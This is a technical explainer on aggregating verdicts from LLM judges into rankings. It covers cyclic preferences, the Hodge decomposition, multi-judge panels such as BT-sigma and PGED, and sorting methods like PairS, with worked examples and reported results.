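The main drawback of Kemeny ranking is the amount of computation it requires. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every long list. Twenty items have about 2.4 × 10^18 possible orders, but a program can find the best one by working through about a million subsets of the items instead. This makes 20 items manageable, but long lists with many cycles may not be.

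The choice of ranking method may not matter much in practice. Liu and colleagues prepared training data with each of three methods, and the resulting judges matched human labels on 70.5% (win-loss rate), 71.4% (Elo) and 71.2% (Bradley-Terry) of pairs.

### What any ranking throws away

Jiang and colleagues use the Hodge decomposition to measure how much of the judge's behaviour a ranking leaves out. It splits a set of comparisons into a part that follows from scores and a part made up of cycles. The method first converts each verdict to a margin, so 0.8 for A over B becomes 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It then finds the scores whose differences best fit the margins by least squares. If every pair has been compared, each answer's score is the sum of its margins divided by the number of answers. The scores here are 0.30 for A, 0.10 for B, 0.05 for C and −0.45 for D, which again matches the order of the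 win totals.

| Pair | Judge's margin | Difference in scores | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B over C | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C over A | 0.20 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| A over D | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| B over D | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| C over D | 0.40 | 0.50 | −0.10 |

The remainder is the cyclic part. Each answer's gains from it against some opponents cancel its losses against others, so it doesn't affect the totals or the ranking. Most of it is a preference of about 0.4 that runs from A to B to C and back to A. The squares of the remainder add up to 0.50 and those of the margins to 1.72, so the ranking leaves out 29% of the variation in the judge's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking.

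The decomposition also shows which parts of the ranking are unreliable. For any three answers, adding the margins around the triangle and dividing by three gives the average cyclic preference per pair. For A, B and C this is (0.6 + 0.4 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4, which is larger than any difference between their scores. In the triangles that include D it is at most 0.2, while D trails the others by at least 0.50. D's last place is therefore reliable, but the order of the other three is not. Jiang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which the ranking can be trusted for items far apart but not for close neighbours, in data where most of the inconsistency comes from triangles rather than longer loops.

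In a round robin, cycles of three account for the entire remainder. When comparisons are missing, the remainder can also include longer loops that contain no fully compared triangle, and the decomposition separates these from the cycles of three. This takes much less computation than Kemeny ranking because finding the scores requires only one least-squares calculation.

A cyclic part doesn't always produce a cycle in the verdicts. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, note that it makes intransitive preferences likely but not certain, and that intransitive preferences appear when the cyclic part dominates the part that scores explain. For example, the judge with probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.95 has a cyclic part of 0.3 per pair, which is enough to make Bradley-Terry and Kemeny disagree. But its hard verdicts are transitive, so counting cycles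 would not detect the problem.

### Noise or several criteria?

Whether the discarded part matters depends on where it comes from. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (2017) treats the cyclic part of crowd workers' comparisons as mainly noise and outliers, and suggests using it to find faulty comparisons. Jiang and colleagues argue against treating it this way in general, because cycles can be a real feature of the data and even one person can produce them by judging on several criteria. A judge might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is shorter.

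If the cyclic part is noise, a fitted ranking is an improvement because it pools many verdicts and lets their errors cancel. If the cyclic part reflects several criteria, the ranking hides a real disagreement between them, and its order of A, B and C depends on how the criteria happened to balance.

Repeating the comparisons can help tell the two apart, because averaging over repeats reduces random variation but leaves a stable cycle in place. A judge that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would need reworded prompts instead. Another test is to ask about each criterion separately. If the cycle disappears within each criterion, combining the criteria probably caused it, and separate rankings may be more informative than a single one.

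Statisticians have also built models that keep the cyclic part. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) studies how to describe the cyclic part with as few components as possible. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) adds a cyclic term to the score differences. Such models can predict that C beats A even though A has the higher score. They describe the judge better, but anyone who needs a single ranking still has to drop the cyclic part.

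### Cycles in high-stakes rankings

*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) applied a simpler measure to decisions about who should get help first. Three small models, Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and a DeepSeek-R1 model distilled into Llama-8B, compared pairs of households seeking homeless services and pairs of patients arriving at an emergency department. The four datasets had 325 to 698 cases each, and the models compared a random 40% of the pairs, with the two cases in random order.

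The measure is the coefficient of consistency, which the statisticians Kendall and Smith introduced in 1940. It equals 1 minus the number of three-way cycles divided by the largest number possible. Pokharel and colleagues describe it as a one-number summary of the triangular part of the Hodge decomposition, but it uses only hard verdicts and so ignores margins. The running example has one cycle out of a possible two, so its coefficient is 0.5, which is also the average for four answers when coin tosses decide the verdicts. For large sets of answers, the coin-toss average is about 0, so coefficients from small and large sets are not directly comparable.

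Llama-3-8B had the fewest cycles on all four datasets. Its coefficients of 0.87 to 0.93 mean that about 2 to 3% of triples were cyclic. Qwen2.5-7B had more, with about 5% on the families dataset. Pokharel and colleagues also ran the procedure twice on different random samples of pairs and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Qwen2.5-7B's two rankings agreed most closely on every dataset, so no judge was best on both measures.

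This can happen because a judge can repeat the same cycles in each run, and the ranking then resolves them in much the same way. The judges differed only modestly, though. On the families dataset, the rank correlation between the two runs was 0.93 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.88 for Llama-3-8B. On the youth dataset it was 0.925 and 0.923, and on the emergency patients all three judges were within 0.003 of each other.

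Pokharel and colleagues also report that the share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as they added cases, whereas it fell quickly in their Bradley-Terry simulation. This difference doesn't support their conclusion that the judges' errors lack the structure the model assumes, because they added items differently in the two settings. In the simulation, new items extended the range of quality, so most triples came to contain items that were far apart and easy to order. With the real data, they varied the number of cases by drawing random subsets from a fixed pool. A random triple from a random subset is also a random triple from the pool, so the share of cycles had to stay the same on average for any judge, including one that follows Bradley-Terry exactly.

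The same fact supports their advice to compare all 435 pairs among 30 cases before running a full ranking. A random sample this small is enough to estimate how often a judge produces cycles. If cycles are rare but repeated rankings disagree, the ranking needs more comparisons. If cycles are common, comparing more pairs won't make the judge more consistent.

Some of the cycles probably come from position bias, because each pair appeared in only one order. The three models are also small and date from 2024 and early 2025, so we can infer little about stronger judges from these rates.

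In simulations with 50 items, Pokharel and colleagues found that Bradley-Terry, the Borda count and Rank Centrality were almost equally accurate. Rank Centrality ranks items by how often a random walk from losers to winners visits them. Bradley-Terry and the Borda count should perform similarly, because they give the same order whenever every pair has been compared.

### Does a tournament agree better with people?

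Xu and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether aggregation improves agreement with humans. They had GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, judge every pairing of 20 models on their answers to the AlpacaEval instructions. They then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the soft verdicts.

A ranking can depend heavily on which model is used as the fixed baseline. Each of the 20 models in the tournament can serve as the baseline, which gives 20 rankings. Only 20% of the models held the same position in all of them, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. This measure is strict, because two neighbours that trade places both count as having moved.

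The underlying contradictions were small. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Differences of this size can reorder closely ranked models.

Xu and colleagues measured agreement with human judgment by comparing the rankings with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They also tested both methods with length control, a statistical correction for the judge's preference for longer answers. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Twenty models form 190 pairs, so readers can convert the published correlations into numbers of pairs.

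| Ranking | Spearman | Kendall | Pairs ordered differently from Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, fixed baseline | 81.4% | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round robin | 85.4% | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, length control | 95.0% | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round robin, length control | 96.4% | 86.3% | 13 |

The round robin agreed better with people in both cases, but the gain was only five pairs out of 190 without length control and four with it. In the published rankings, two of those four pairs involve Qwen1.5-72B, which dropped from seventh to ninth, below an early GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. A third pair is Claude 2 and Mistral Medium, which were only three points apart on Chatbot Arena. The round robin also did better than AlpacaEval when Xu and colleagues drew smaller groups of models at random, but all the groups came from the same 20 models and the same verdicts, so this adds little independent evidence.

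It is also unclear whether removing contradictions produced the gain. The judge's overall win rates contained no cycle among the 20 models, so the Bradley-Terry model had none to remove at that level. Because every model was compared with every other on the same instructions, the Bradley-Terry ranking must match the order of average win rates, so a simple average would have agreed with people equally well.

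The round robin uses much more evidence than a fixed baseline. It covers 190 pairs of models where the baseline needs 19, and Xu and colleagues judged each answer pair four times, twice in each order, so it took 40 times as many calls as judging each answer once against the baseline. The extra evidence alone would probably bring some improvement. A fairer test would give the fixed-baseline method the same number of calls, for example by using more instructions. Xu and colleagues do offer a Swiss-style tournament that needs far fewer comparisons than the round robin.

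Soft verdicts separately improved the ranking slightly. Without length control, counting each comparison as a plain win or loss lowered the Spearman correlation from 85.4% to 84.4%. In terms of Kendall's correlation, the ranking then differed from Chatbot Arena on 32 pairs instead of 30.

Length control mattered much more than the tournament. It raised AlpacaEval's Spearman correlation by 13.6 points, compared with 4.0 for switching to a round robin, and it corrected 18 pairs instead of five. Part of this may be due to the reference Xu and colleagues used, a version of Chatbot Arena that adjusts people's votes for style, including length, which a length-corrected judge will naturally match more closely.

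Even so, if a judge favours long answers whatever the opponent, adding opponents doesn't cancel that preference, and the fitted scores treat it as quality. Yi-34B was 17th on Chatbot Arena but seventh on AlpacaEval, and the round robin only moved it to eighth. Length control moved it to 14th under both methods.

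## Can several inconsistent judges be combined into one ranking?

Fitting one ranking to a judge's verdicts removes the contradictions but keeps the judge's biases. Other judges may have different biases, so another option is to pool the verdicts of several models.

How much this helps depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge's log-odds for x over y are d + c + u + e, where

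- d is the quality difference,
- c is an error that all the judges share, such as a preference for long answers,
- u is a steady error of this judge alone, and
- e is noise that changes with every call.

Asking one judge many times averages out e, the error that varies between calls, and asking many judges also averages out u, the bias particular to each judge. Neither removes c, the bias the judges share. If every judge on a panel prefers long answers, the panel will rank long answers too high, and adding judges with the same preference will only make the ranking look more certain.

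### How many independent judges is a panel worth?

If n judges have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average verdict is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. This number approaches 1/ρ as n grows. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across three sets of questions about how two sentences relate and one set of answer pairs from RewardBench, the panel was equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent judges. On RewardBench, its majority vote was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single judge and an expected 99.5% for independent judges with the same individual accuracy. On one of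 the sentence tasks, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

Choosing models from different companies does not make the judges independent. The most strongly correlated pair in that panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 RewardBench pairs, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. The paper's main panel, five small open models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth 3.5. But the three large models were right far more often, so a panel worth more independent judges is not necessarily more accurate.

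Some of the overlap in strong judges' errors may come from faulty reference labels, because a wrong label makes every judge that got the pair right look wrong. If 3% of labels were wrong, judges that erred independently on 5% of pairs would appear to have an error correlation of 0.33. Hossain and colleagues found that random label errors barely changed their estimate, but they tested this on the small models, which make so many mistakes that a few bad labels hardly matter.

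Shared errors also affect significance tests. Ten judges voting on 100 answer pairs produce 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many samples of 100 pairs from one RewardBench category. In 28% of these samples, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference, while a test that counted each pair once did not. In the mathematics category, this happened in at most 2% of samples.

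### How plain averaging goes wrong

The simplest way to pool judges is to average their soft verdicts for each pair. This gives the most influence to the judges whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, whether or not they are more accurate. If two cautious judges give A a probability of 0.6 against B and an overconfident third gives it 0.05, the average is 0.42 and B wins. An erratic judge with extreme probabilities also distorts the average, but in different directions for different pairs.

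Fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the judges' verdicts at once is no better than averaging the judges first and fitting the model to the averages. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) show in *Who can we trust?* that both methods give the same scores.

### BT-sigma: one reliability parameter per judge

Their alternative, BT-sigma, adds a parameter σ(k) for each judge k. The chance that this judge prefers answer i to answer j becomes

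P(k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s(i) − s(j)) / σ(k))).

All judges share the same scores s but differ in how strongly a score difference affects their verdicts. If one item's score is 2 higher than another's, a judge with σ = 1 picks it with probability 88%, and a judge with σ = 4 with probability 62%.

The method first averages each judge's verdicts over both orders. An optimiser then starts from random values and adjusts all the scores and all the σ's together until they maximise the log-likelihood, which is the sum over judges and pairs of

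p × ln P(k prefers i to j) + (1 − p) × ln P(k prefers j to i),

where p is the judge's soft verdict for i over j. It uses no human labels. Doubling every score and every σ changes nothing, so σ is meaningful only in comparison with other judges.

When the derivatives are set to zero, the equation for an answer's score divides each judge's deviation from the model's probability by that judge's σ, so a judge with σ = 4 has a quarter of the weight of a judge with σ = 1. The value of σ depends on how well the judge's verdicts follow the shared scores. If the verdicts contradict the scores as much as they support them, σ grows without limit and the judge loses all influence.

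Qian and colleagues tested the method with eight open judges from 2023 or 2024, each with three to nine billion parameters. The judges compared news summaries (SummEval), dialogue replies (Topical-Chat) and search results (NovelEval). The numbers are rank correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Method | SummEval | Topical-Chat | NovelEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 45.2 | 54.6 | 43.6 |
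| Bradley-Terry | 49.4 | 58.5 | 45.3 |
| BT-sigma | 50.5 | 59.9 | 46.9 |
| Best single judge (Gemma-2-9B), Bradley-Terry | 50.4 | 59.4 | 45.3 |

BT-sigma beat plain averaging by 3.3 to 5.3 points, but most of that gain probably didn't come from modelling the judges' reliability. Plain averaging and standard Bradley-Terry produce the same ranking in a round robin like this one, so the first two rows should be identical if they used the same verdicts. They probably differ because Qian and colleagues describe averaging over both presentation orders only for the Bradley-Terry methods. The reliability parameters added 1.1 to 1.6 points. The NovelEval figures cover only seven of 21 questions, because the researchers dropped those on which the judges did no better than chance.

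Even so, BT-sigma did slightly better on SummEval and Topical-Chat than a method that used human labels to correct each judge's overconfidence.

### What the parameter can and cannot detect

Across the eight judges, the correlation between estimated reliability (1/σ) and the share of triples that contained no cycle was 0.90 on SummEval and 0.93 on Topical-Chat. This is partly built in, since no set of scores can fit a judge whose verdicts often form cycles. The correlation between 1/σ and agreement with people was lower, at 0.72 and 0.67. These figures are rough with only eight judges, but one would expect a parameter that measures noise to track cycles more closely than agreement with people.

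BT-sigma can't detect an error that all the judges share, because the error becomes part of the fitted scores. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without human labels, a consistent but biased majority looks the same as a correct one.

BT-sigma can also treat a judge as reliable merely because it is confident. Suppose each question has two answers, and one judge always gives the longer answer a probability of 0.95, while two others always give the shorter one 0.75. Plain averaging picks the shorter answer, with an average probability of 0.52. BT-sigma picks the longer one because that gives a better fit. Its log-likelihood is −1.58 per question when it fits the confident judge perfectly and treats the other two as random guessers, and −1.82 when it does the reverse.

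*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for hard verdicts that is closely related to BT-sigma. The paper stresses that the method's judge parameter measures how sharply a judge separates answers along the fitted ranking, not whether the judge is correct. On Chatbot Arena data, where ten LLM judges ranked 20 early chat models, the method raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on people's votes from 0.970 to 0.996. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, the correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference was the same method's ranking from the full data, which gave the method an advantage.

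A single parameter also fails when one judge is better than the others at a particular task. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a coding expert and two generalists compare a correct but terse answer with a polished one that contains a fatal bug. The expert prefers the correct answer, the generalists prefer the polished one, and the pooled verdict gives the correct answer only a 31% chance of winning. More comparisons make this result more certain. Changing σ can't represent the expert's view, because σ can stretch or shrink the shared ranking but not reverse it. Yu and colleagues' model lets each judge depart from the consensus in its own way. This exposes the disagreement, but the consensus still favours the buggy answer, and someone has to know which judge is the expert.

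### PGED: merging preference graphs

*Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents PGED (Preference Graph Ensemble and Denoising), a method that removes cycles from the judges' combined verdicts. PGED draws each judge's verdicts as a graph with arrows from winners to losers, weighted by the number of wins. It adds up the weights from all the judges, then deletes arrows until no cycle is left, aiming to delete as little weight as possible. Finally, it ranks each answer by how many others it can reach along the remaining arrows.

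If the deletion step were exact, the result would be a weighted Kemeny ranking of the pooled verdicts. Finding that ranking is NP-hard, so PGED uses a shortcut. It places any answer with no remaining wins at the bottom and any answer with no remaining losses at the top. If there are neither, it places the answer with the largest surplus of wins over losses in the highest open position. It repeats this until every answer is ranked, then deletes every arrow that points against the final order.

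This example uses soft verdicts instead of win counts. Judge 1 is the judge from the running example, without answer D. Judge 2 prefers B to A at 0.6, B to C at 0.8 and A to C at 0.55, which fits the ranking B, A, C. The table gives both judges' margins, with a minus sign where a judge prefers the other answer.

| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
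| C over A | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Judge 2's verdicts contain no cycle, but the merged graph still does. The smallest repair deletes the preference for C over A, which has a weight of 0.1, and gives the ranking A, B, C. The shortcut misses this repair because it places B first, as the item with the largest surplus (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6). Only the preference for C over A then remains, so C comes second and A last. This order deletes the preference for A over B, which has a weight of 0.4. Bradley-Terry, which ranks by totals, gives a third ranking: B, A, C. When the merged verdicts are this cyclic, the ranking depends as much on the method as on the judges.

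Hu and colleagues had Qwen2-72B write ten answers to each question in five benchmarks and used different judges to pick the best one. The figures are average scores of the chosen answers.

| Judge | Score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 53.1 |
| Qwen2-72B, cycles removed | 55.0 |
| Three small judges, majority vote | 53.7 |
| Three small judges, merged graph | 54.9 |
| Three small judges, PGED | 57.0 |

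The small judges were Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B. With PGED, they outscored the large judge by 3.9 points, but removing cycles from the large judge's verdicts as well cuts that lead by about half. The large judge was about ten times larger but hardly better in this task than the individual small judges, which each scored between 52.0 and 52.7.

PGED provably recovers the true ranking with high probability if the judges err independently and get each pair right more than half the time. Real judges don't err independently, and the bound is also too loose to be useful for small panels. For ten answers and judges that reverse 30% of pairs, it guarantees nothing for panels of fewer than about 225 judges.

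### When is a panel worth its cost?

If several judges are equally good, spreading a fixed number of calls across them should do at least as well as sending every call to one, because it also averages out the errors each judge repeats. Usually, though, the other judges are worse. In the BT-sigma experiments, Gemma-2-9B alone came within 1.6 points of the full panel on every dataset, with an eighth of the calls. With hard verdicts on Topical-Chat, it reached 63.7, versus 60.2 for the panel with reliability parameters. Kohli notes that earlier evidence for panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one. Weighting the nine judges by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their votes, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting.

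Calling one judge repeatedly can be cost-effective when its verdicts vary between calls. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reports that a small model sampled eight times scored 79.2% on RewardBench 2 at 1.2 times the baseline cost. Adding grading criteria raised its score to 81.5%, which matched the full-size model sampled eight times and cost about a quarter as much.

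Weak judges can be useful if they make different mistakes from strong ones. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six frontier models, the accuracy of their majority vote rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench and from 67.3% to 71.3% on a set of safety comparisons. Some of this gain may come just from having an odd number of judges, because ties counted as errors and six judges can tie more easily than eleven.

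Only human labels can show which judge is best or whether the whole panel is systematically wrong. They also allow better weighting, but the weighting should be simple. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (Zhu, Xie and Rao, 2026) compares simple weighting of up to seven judges with a table that estimates the human verdict separately for every pattern of judge verdicts. Even with two possible verdicts per judge, seven judges produce 128 patterns, many of which rarely or never appear in a small sample. Simple weighting had the lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and the difference was clear in 11 of those. In Kohli's data, about 200 labelled items were enough for a stable estimate of how much the judges' errors overlap, though a sample that small can't reliably separate judges whose accuracy differs by only two or three points.

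## Can sorting produce a ranking from few comparisons?

Comparing every pair of 16 answers takes 120 comparisons, or 240 if each pair is judged in both orders, and a panel multiplies that by the number of judges. Sorting algorithms need far fewer because they skip comparisons whose results follow from earlier ones. If the judge has preferred A to B and B to C, the algorithm places A above C without asking the judge to compare them. This shortcut relies on transitivity, which LLM judges often violate.

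### Merge sort with a judge

Merge sort splits the answers into two halves, sorts each half in the same way, and merges the two sorted lists. To merge them, it has the judge compare the top remaining answers of the two lists and moves the winner to the end of the merged list. It repeats this until one list is empty, then appends what is left of the other.

For N answers, where N is a power of two, this takes at most N log₂ N − N + 1 comparisons, which is 49 for 16 answers. No sorting method can do much better in the worst case. Sixteen answers have about 2.1 × 10^13 possible orders, and a comparison can't be relied on to rule out more than half of those that remain, so any method can need at least 45 comparisons.

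| Method | 16 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout tournament (finds only a winner) | 15 | 99 |
| Merge sort, at most | 49 | 573 |
| Every pair | 120 | 4,950 |

A knockout tournament picks a single best answer with the fewest comparisons, and *Knockout LLM Assessment* (2025) applies this format to LLM judges. But if the verdicts contain a cycle, the winner can depend on how the answers are paired. In the running example, A, B or C can win.

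### Why merge sort never finds a cycle

The judge in the running example prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and prefers all three to D. Merge sort returns a different ranking for each way of splitting the four answers into halves:

| Starting halves | Verdicts, in the order collected | Ranking | Verdict never collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A, B) and (C, D) | A over B, C over D, C over A, A over D, B over D | C, A, B, D | B over C |
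| (B, C) and (A, D) | B over C, A over D, A over B, B over D, C over D | A, B, C, D | C over A |
| (A, C) and (B, D) | C over A, B over D, B over C, C over D, A over D | B, C, A, D | A over B |

Each run makes five of the six possible comparisons, and the one it skips would have contradicted its ranking.

When a judge's verdicts form a cycle, merge sort always skips at least one of them. If one answer beats another in a merge, it enters the merged list first, and later merges never change the order within a list. The final ranking therefore agrees with every verdict that merge sort collected, and no ranking can agree with all the verdicts in a cycle.

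A coherent ranking is therefore no evidence that the judge is coherent. Pokharel and colleagues give the extreme example of a method that shuffles the candidates at random and reports comparisons that fit the shuffle. It never produces a cycle, but each run gives an unrelated ranking. Sorting again from a different starting order is a simple check. If the two rankings differ, the judge's verdicts are cyclic, depend on which answer is shown first or vary between calls.

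### What one wrong verdict costs

Skipping comparisons also removes evidence that could correct a mistake. Suppose the true order of four answers is P, Q, R, S, and the judge gets every pair right except that it prefers S to P. If merge sort starts from the halves (P, S) and (Q, R), it puts S above P. It then finds that Q and R both beat S, and returns Q, R, S, P. One wrong verdict has put the best answer last and three pairs in the wrong order. Merge sort never compared P with Q or R. The judge would have preferred P both times, and a Kemeny ranking of all six verdicts would have recovered the true order.

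In *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, Gui and Shen (2026) studied this effect mathematically, including in quicksort, which picks an answer at random, compares all the others with it, and then sorts the winners and the losers separately in the same way. Gui and Shen found that if every verdict has the same small chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, quicksort's ranking of a long list contains about twice as many wrong pairs as the judge's raw verdicts on every pair.

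The factor of two is an average, and it depends on which verdicts are wrong. Quicksort compares two answers that are d places apart in the true order with probability 2/(d + 1). If it compares them and the verdict is wrong, one of the two ends up d places from where it belongs, which puts d pairs in the wrong order. A wrong verdict therefore puts 2d/(d + 1) pairs in the wrong order on average, which is 1 for neighbours and approaches 2 for answers far apart. LLM judges make most of their mistakes on answers of similar quality, so the real factor is probably closer to 1.

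### PairS: searching for a better merge

PairS, the sorting method that Liu, Zhou and colleagues introduced in March 2024, uses soft verdicts to reconsider close comparisons. It starts from a likelihood that covers every pair. For a given ranking, this is the product of

P(i over j) for every pair in which the ranking places i above j.

The ranking with the highest likelihood is a Kemeny ranking with each contradiction weighted by its log-odds. Finding this ranking is computationally hard and requires a verdict on every pair, so PairS keeps only the probabilities for neighbours in the ranking. For a ranking A, B, C, D, these are P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(C over D).

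The running example shows what this simplification loses:

| Ranking | Likelihood over all pairs | Likelihood over neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.113 | 0.392 |
| C, A, B, D | 0.073 | 0.384 |
| B, C, A, D | 0.042 | 0.378 |

Each of the three rankings contradicts one verdict, which compares two answers that are not adjacent in that ranking. The simplified likelihood ignores that verdict, so the three rankings look almost equally good.

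The simplified likelihood is best seen as a practical shortcut, because the theoretical case for it is weak. Its derivation assumes that the probability that A beats C is at most the average of the probabilities that A beats B and that B beats C. But in the Bradley-Terry model, whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, the probability that A beats C is higher than both.

The basic version, PairS-greedy, is ordinary merge sort. The other version, PairS-beam, keeps several partly merged lists at once, a technique called beam search. At each step it does the following for every list:

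1. It gets the judge's probability p for the two answers that could come next.
2. It computes the entropy, −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is highest (0.69) when p = 0.5.
3. If the entropy is above a threshold, it makes two copies of the list, one continuing with each answer. Otherwise it continues only with the winner.
4. It ranks all the resulting lists by the likelihood over neighbours and keeps the best ones, up to a fixed number called the beam size.

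The main experiments used a threshold of 0.6, so the search tried both options when p was between about 0.29 and 0.71, assuming natural logarithms.

With a beam size of 2, merging the halves (A, B) and (C, D) starts by comparing A with C. The judge gives A a probability of only 0.4, which is uncertain, so the search starts one list with A and another with C. The probability of 0.7 for B over C also counts as uncertain, so the first list splits into (A, B), with likelihood 0.8, and (A, C), with 0.4. A clearly beats D, so the second list becomes (C, A), with 0.6. The search drops (A, C) and completes the other two as (A, B, C, D), with 0.392, and (C, A, B, D), with 0.384. It returns (A, B, C, D), whereas merge sort returned (C, A, B, D).

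To get this improvement, the search compared all six pairs, as many as a round robin would. The result still depends on the starting order. If the starting halves are (A, C) and (B, D), the search can't return A, B, C, D at any beam size, because the first merge fixes C above A.

For large sets, a third version sorts a random sample of about 100 texts, the anchors, and places every other text among them by binary search. It compares each new text with the middle anchor, then with the middle anchor of the remaining half, and so on. This takes about seven comparisons per text, so the total grows in proportion to the number of texts. But a wrong verdict at the first step permanently puts a text in the wrong half, and two texts that land between the same anchors are never compared with each other.

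### How well PairS works

Liu, Zhou and colleagues ran both main versions ten times with different random seeds and compared the rankings with human ratings of coherence. The numbers are mean rank correlations multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation across runs.

| Judge | Method | News Room | SummEval | HANNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Greedy | 55.7 ± 1.6 | 25.6 ± 0.9 | 33.2 ± 3.2 |
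| | Beam | 54.7 ± 0.9 | 27.6 ± 0.9 | 33.8 ± 2.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | Greedy | 39.5 ± 1.7 | 14.9 ± 1.9 | 29.4 ± 2.7 |
| | Beam | 43.2 ± 1.3 | 16.0 ± 1.4 | 33.9 ± 1.5 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Greedy | 54.6 ± 1.6 | 36.2 ± 0.6 | 33.7 ± 2.2 |
| | Beam | 55.9 ± 0.7 | 41.7 ± 0.4 | 36.2 ± 1.0 |

Beam search raised the mean in eight of the nine cases and usually reduced the spread. The spread probably understates how much the rankings changed, because two quite different rankings can agree equally well with people.

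Beam search reached a higher correlation than merge sort but used many more queries. On all 1,056 HANNA stories with Mistral 7B, beam search reached 32.0 with 24,733 queries, while merge sort reached 30.4 with 9,762. The anchor version reached 29.3 with 7,571. Even beam search used less than 5% of the roughly 557,000 comparisons in a round robin.

The main evidence for efficiency comes from SummEval, which has 16 summaries of each article. PairS-greedy typically needed about 30% as many comparisons as Elo ratings to agree with people equally well. However, Elo is easy to beat here because it received randomly chosen pairs and its ratings depend on the order of the results. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested the win-loss rate, but not a Bradley-Terry model.

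With order averaging, PairS-greedy generally did better than Elo or the win-loss rate, even when those methods used all 240 comparisons. Sorting can't have had more information about the judge's preferences than the full set contains. A likely reason for its advantage is that PairS used averaged soft verdicts, while Elo and win-loss rates normally count wins.

In the best-known PairS result, GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with human ratings of coherence on SummEval rose from 0.44 when it scored summaries directly to 0.53 when it compared them in pairs. This gain is weak evidence about repairing contradictions, because direct scores can't form cycles. Comparing merge sort with beam search is a better test of repair, and both reached 0.53. Liu, Zhou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4-Turbo was transitive enough for merge sort to find a near-optimal ranking.

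### Ranking a hundred passages on a budget

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 on sorting with LLM judges concerns web and document search. A fast keyword method called BM25 typically retrieves 100 passages, and an LLM then reorders them by relevance to the query. Researchers usually measure the result with NDCG@10, which scores the top ten passages using human relevance labels and gives more weight to higher positions. The scores below are out of 100.

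Counting comparisons can be misleading when a model can process several prompts at once. Quicksort can compare many passages with the same reference passage in parallel, while heapsort, a common choice, makes its comparisons one after another. Wisznia, Bolaños and colleagues (2025), in *Are Optimal Algorithms Still Optimal?*, found that heapsort needed the fewest model runs when each run handled one comparison. With two comparisons per run, quicksort needed 44% fewer runs than heapsort. Fewer runs reduce waiting time but not necessarily cost, because the judge still processes the same number of passages.

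A sort may also be of little use if it runs out of calls before it finishes. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) limited each method to between 100 and 500 calls, with Flan-T5-XL, a small older model, as judge. After 200 calls, heapsort scored 6.1, far below the 49.3 that BM25 scored without an LLM. They also tested an algorithm designed for noisy comparisons, which runs small tournaments and concentrates on likely top passages. With 300 calls it scored 66.1, against 56.4 for the best sorting method. With 500 calls, heapsort scored 68.2, slightly more than the best tournament version.

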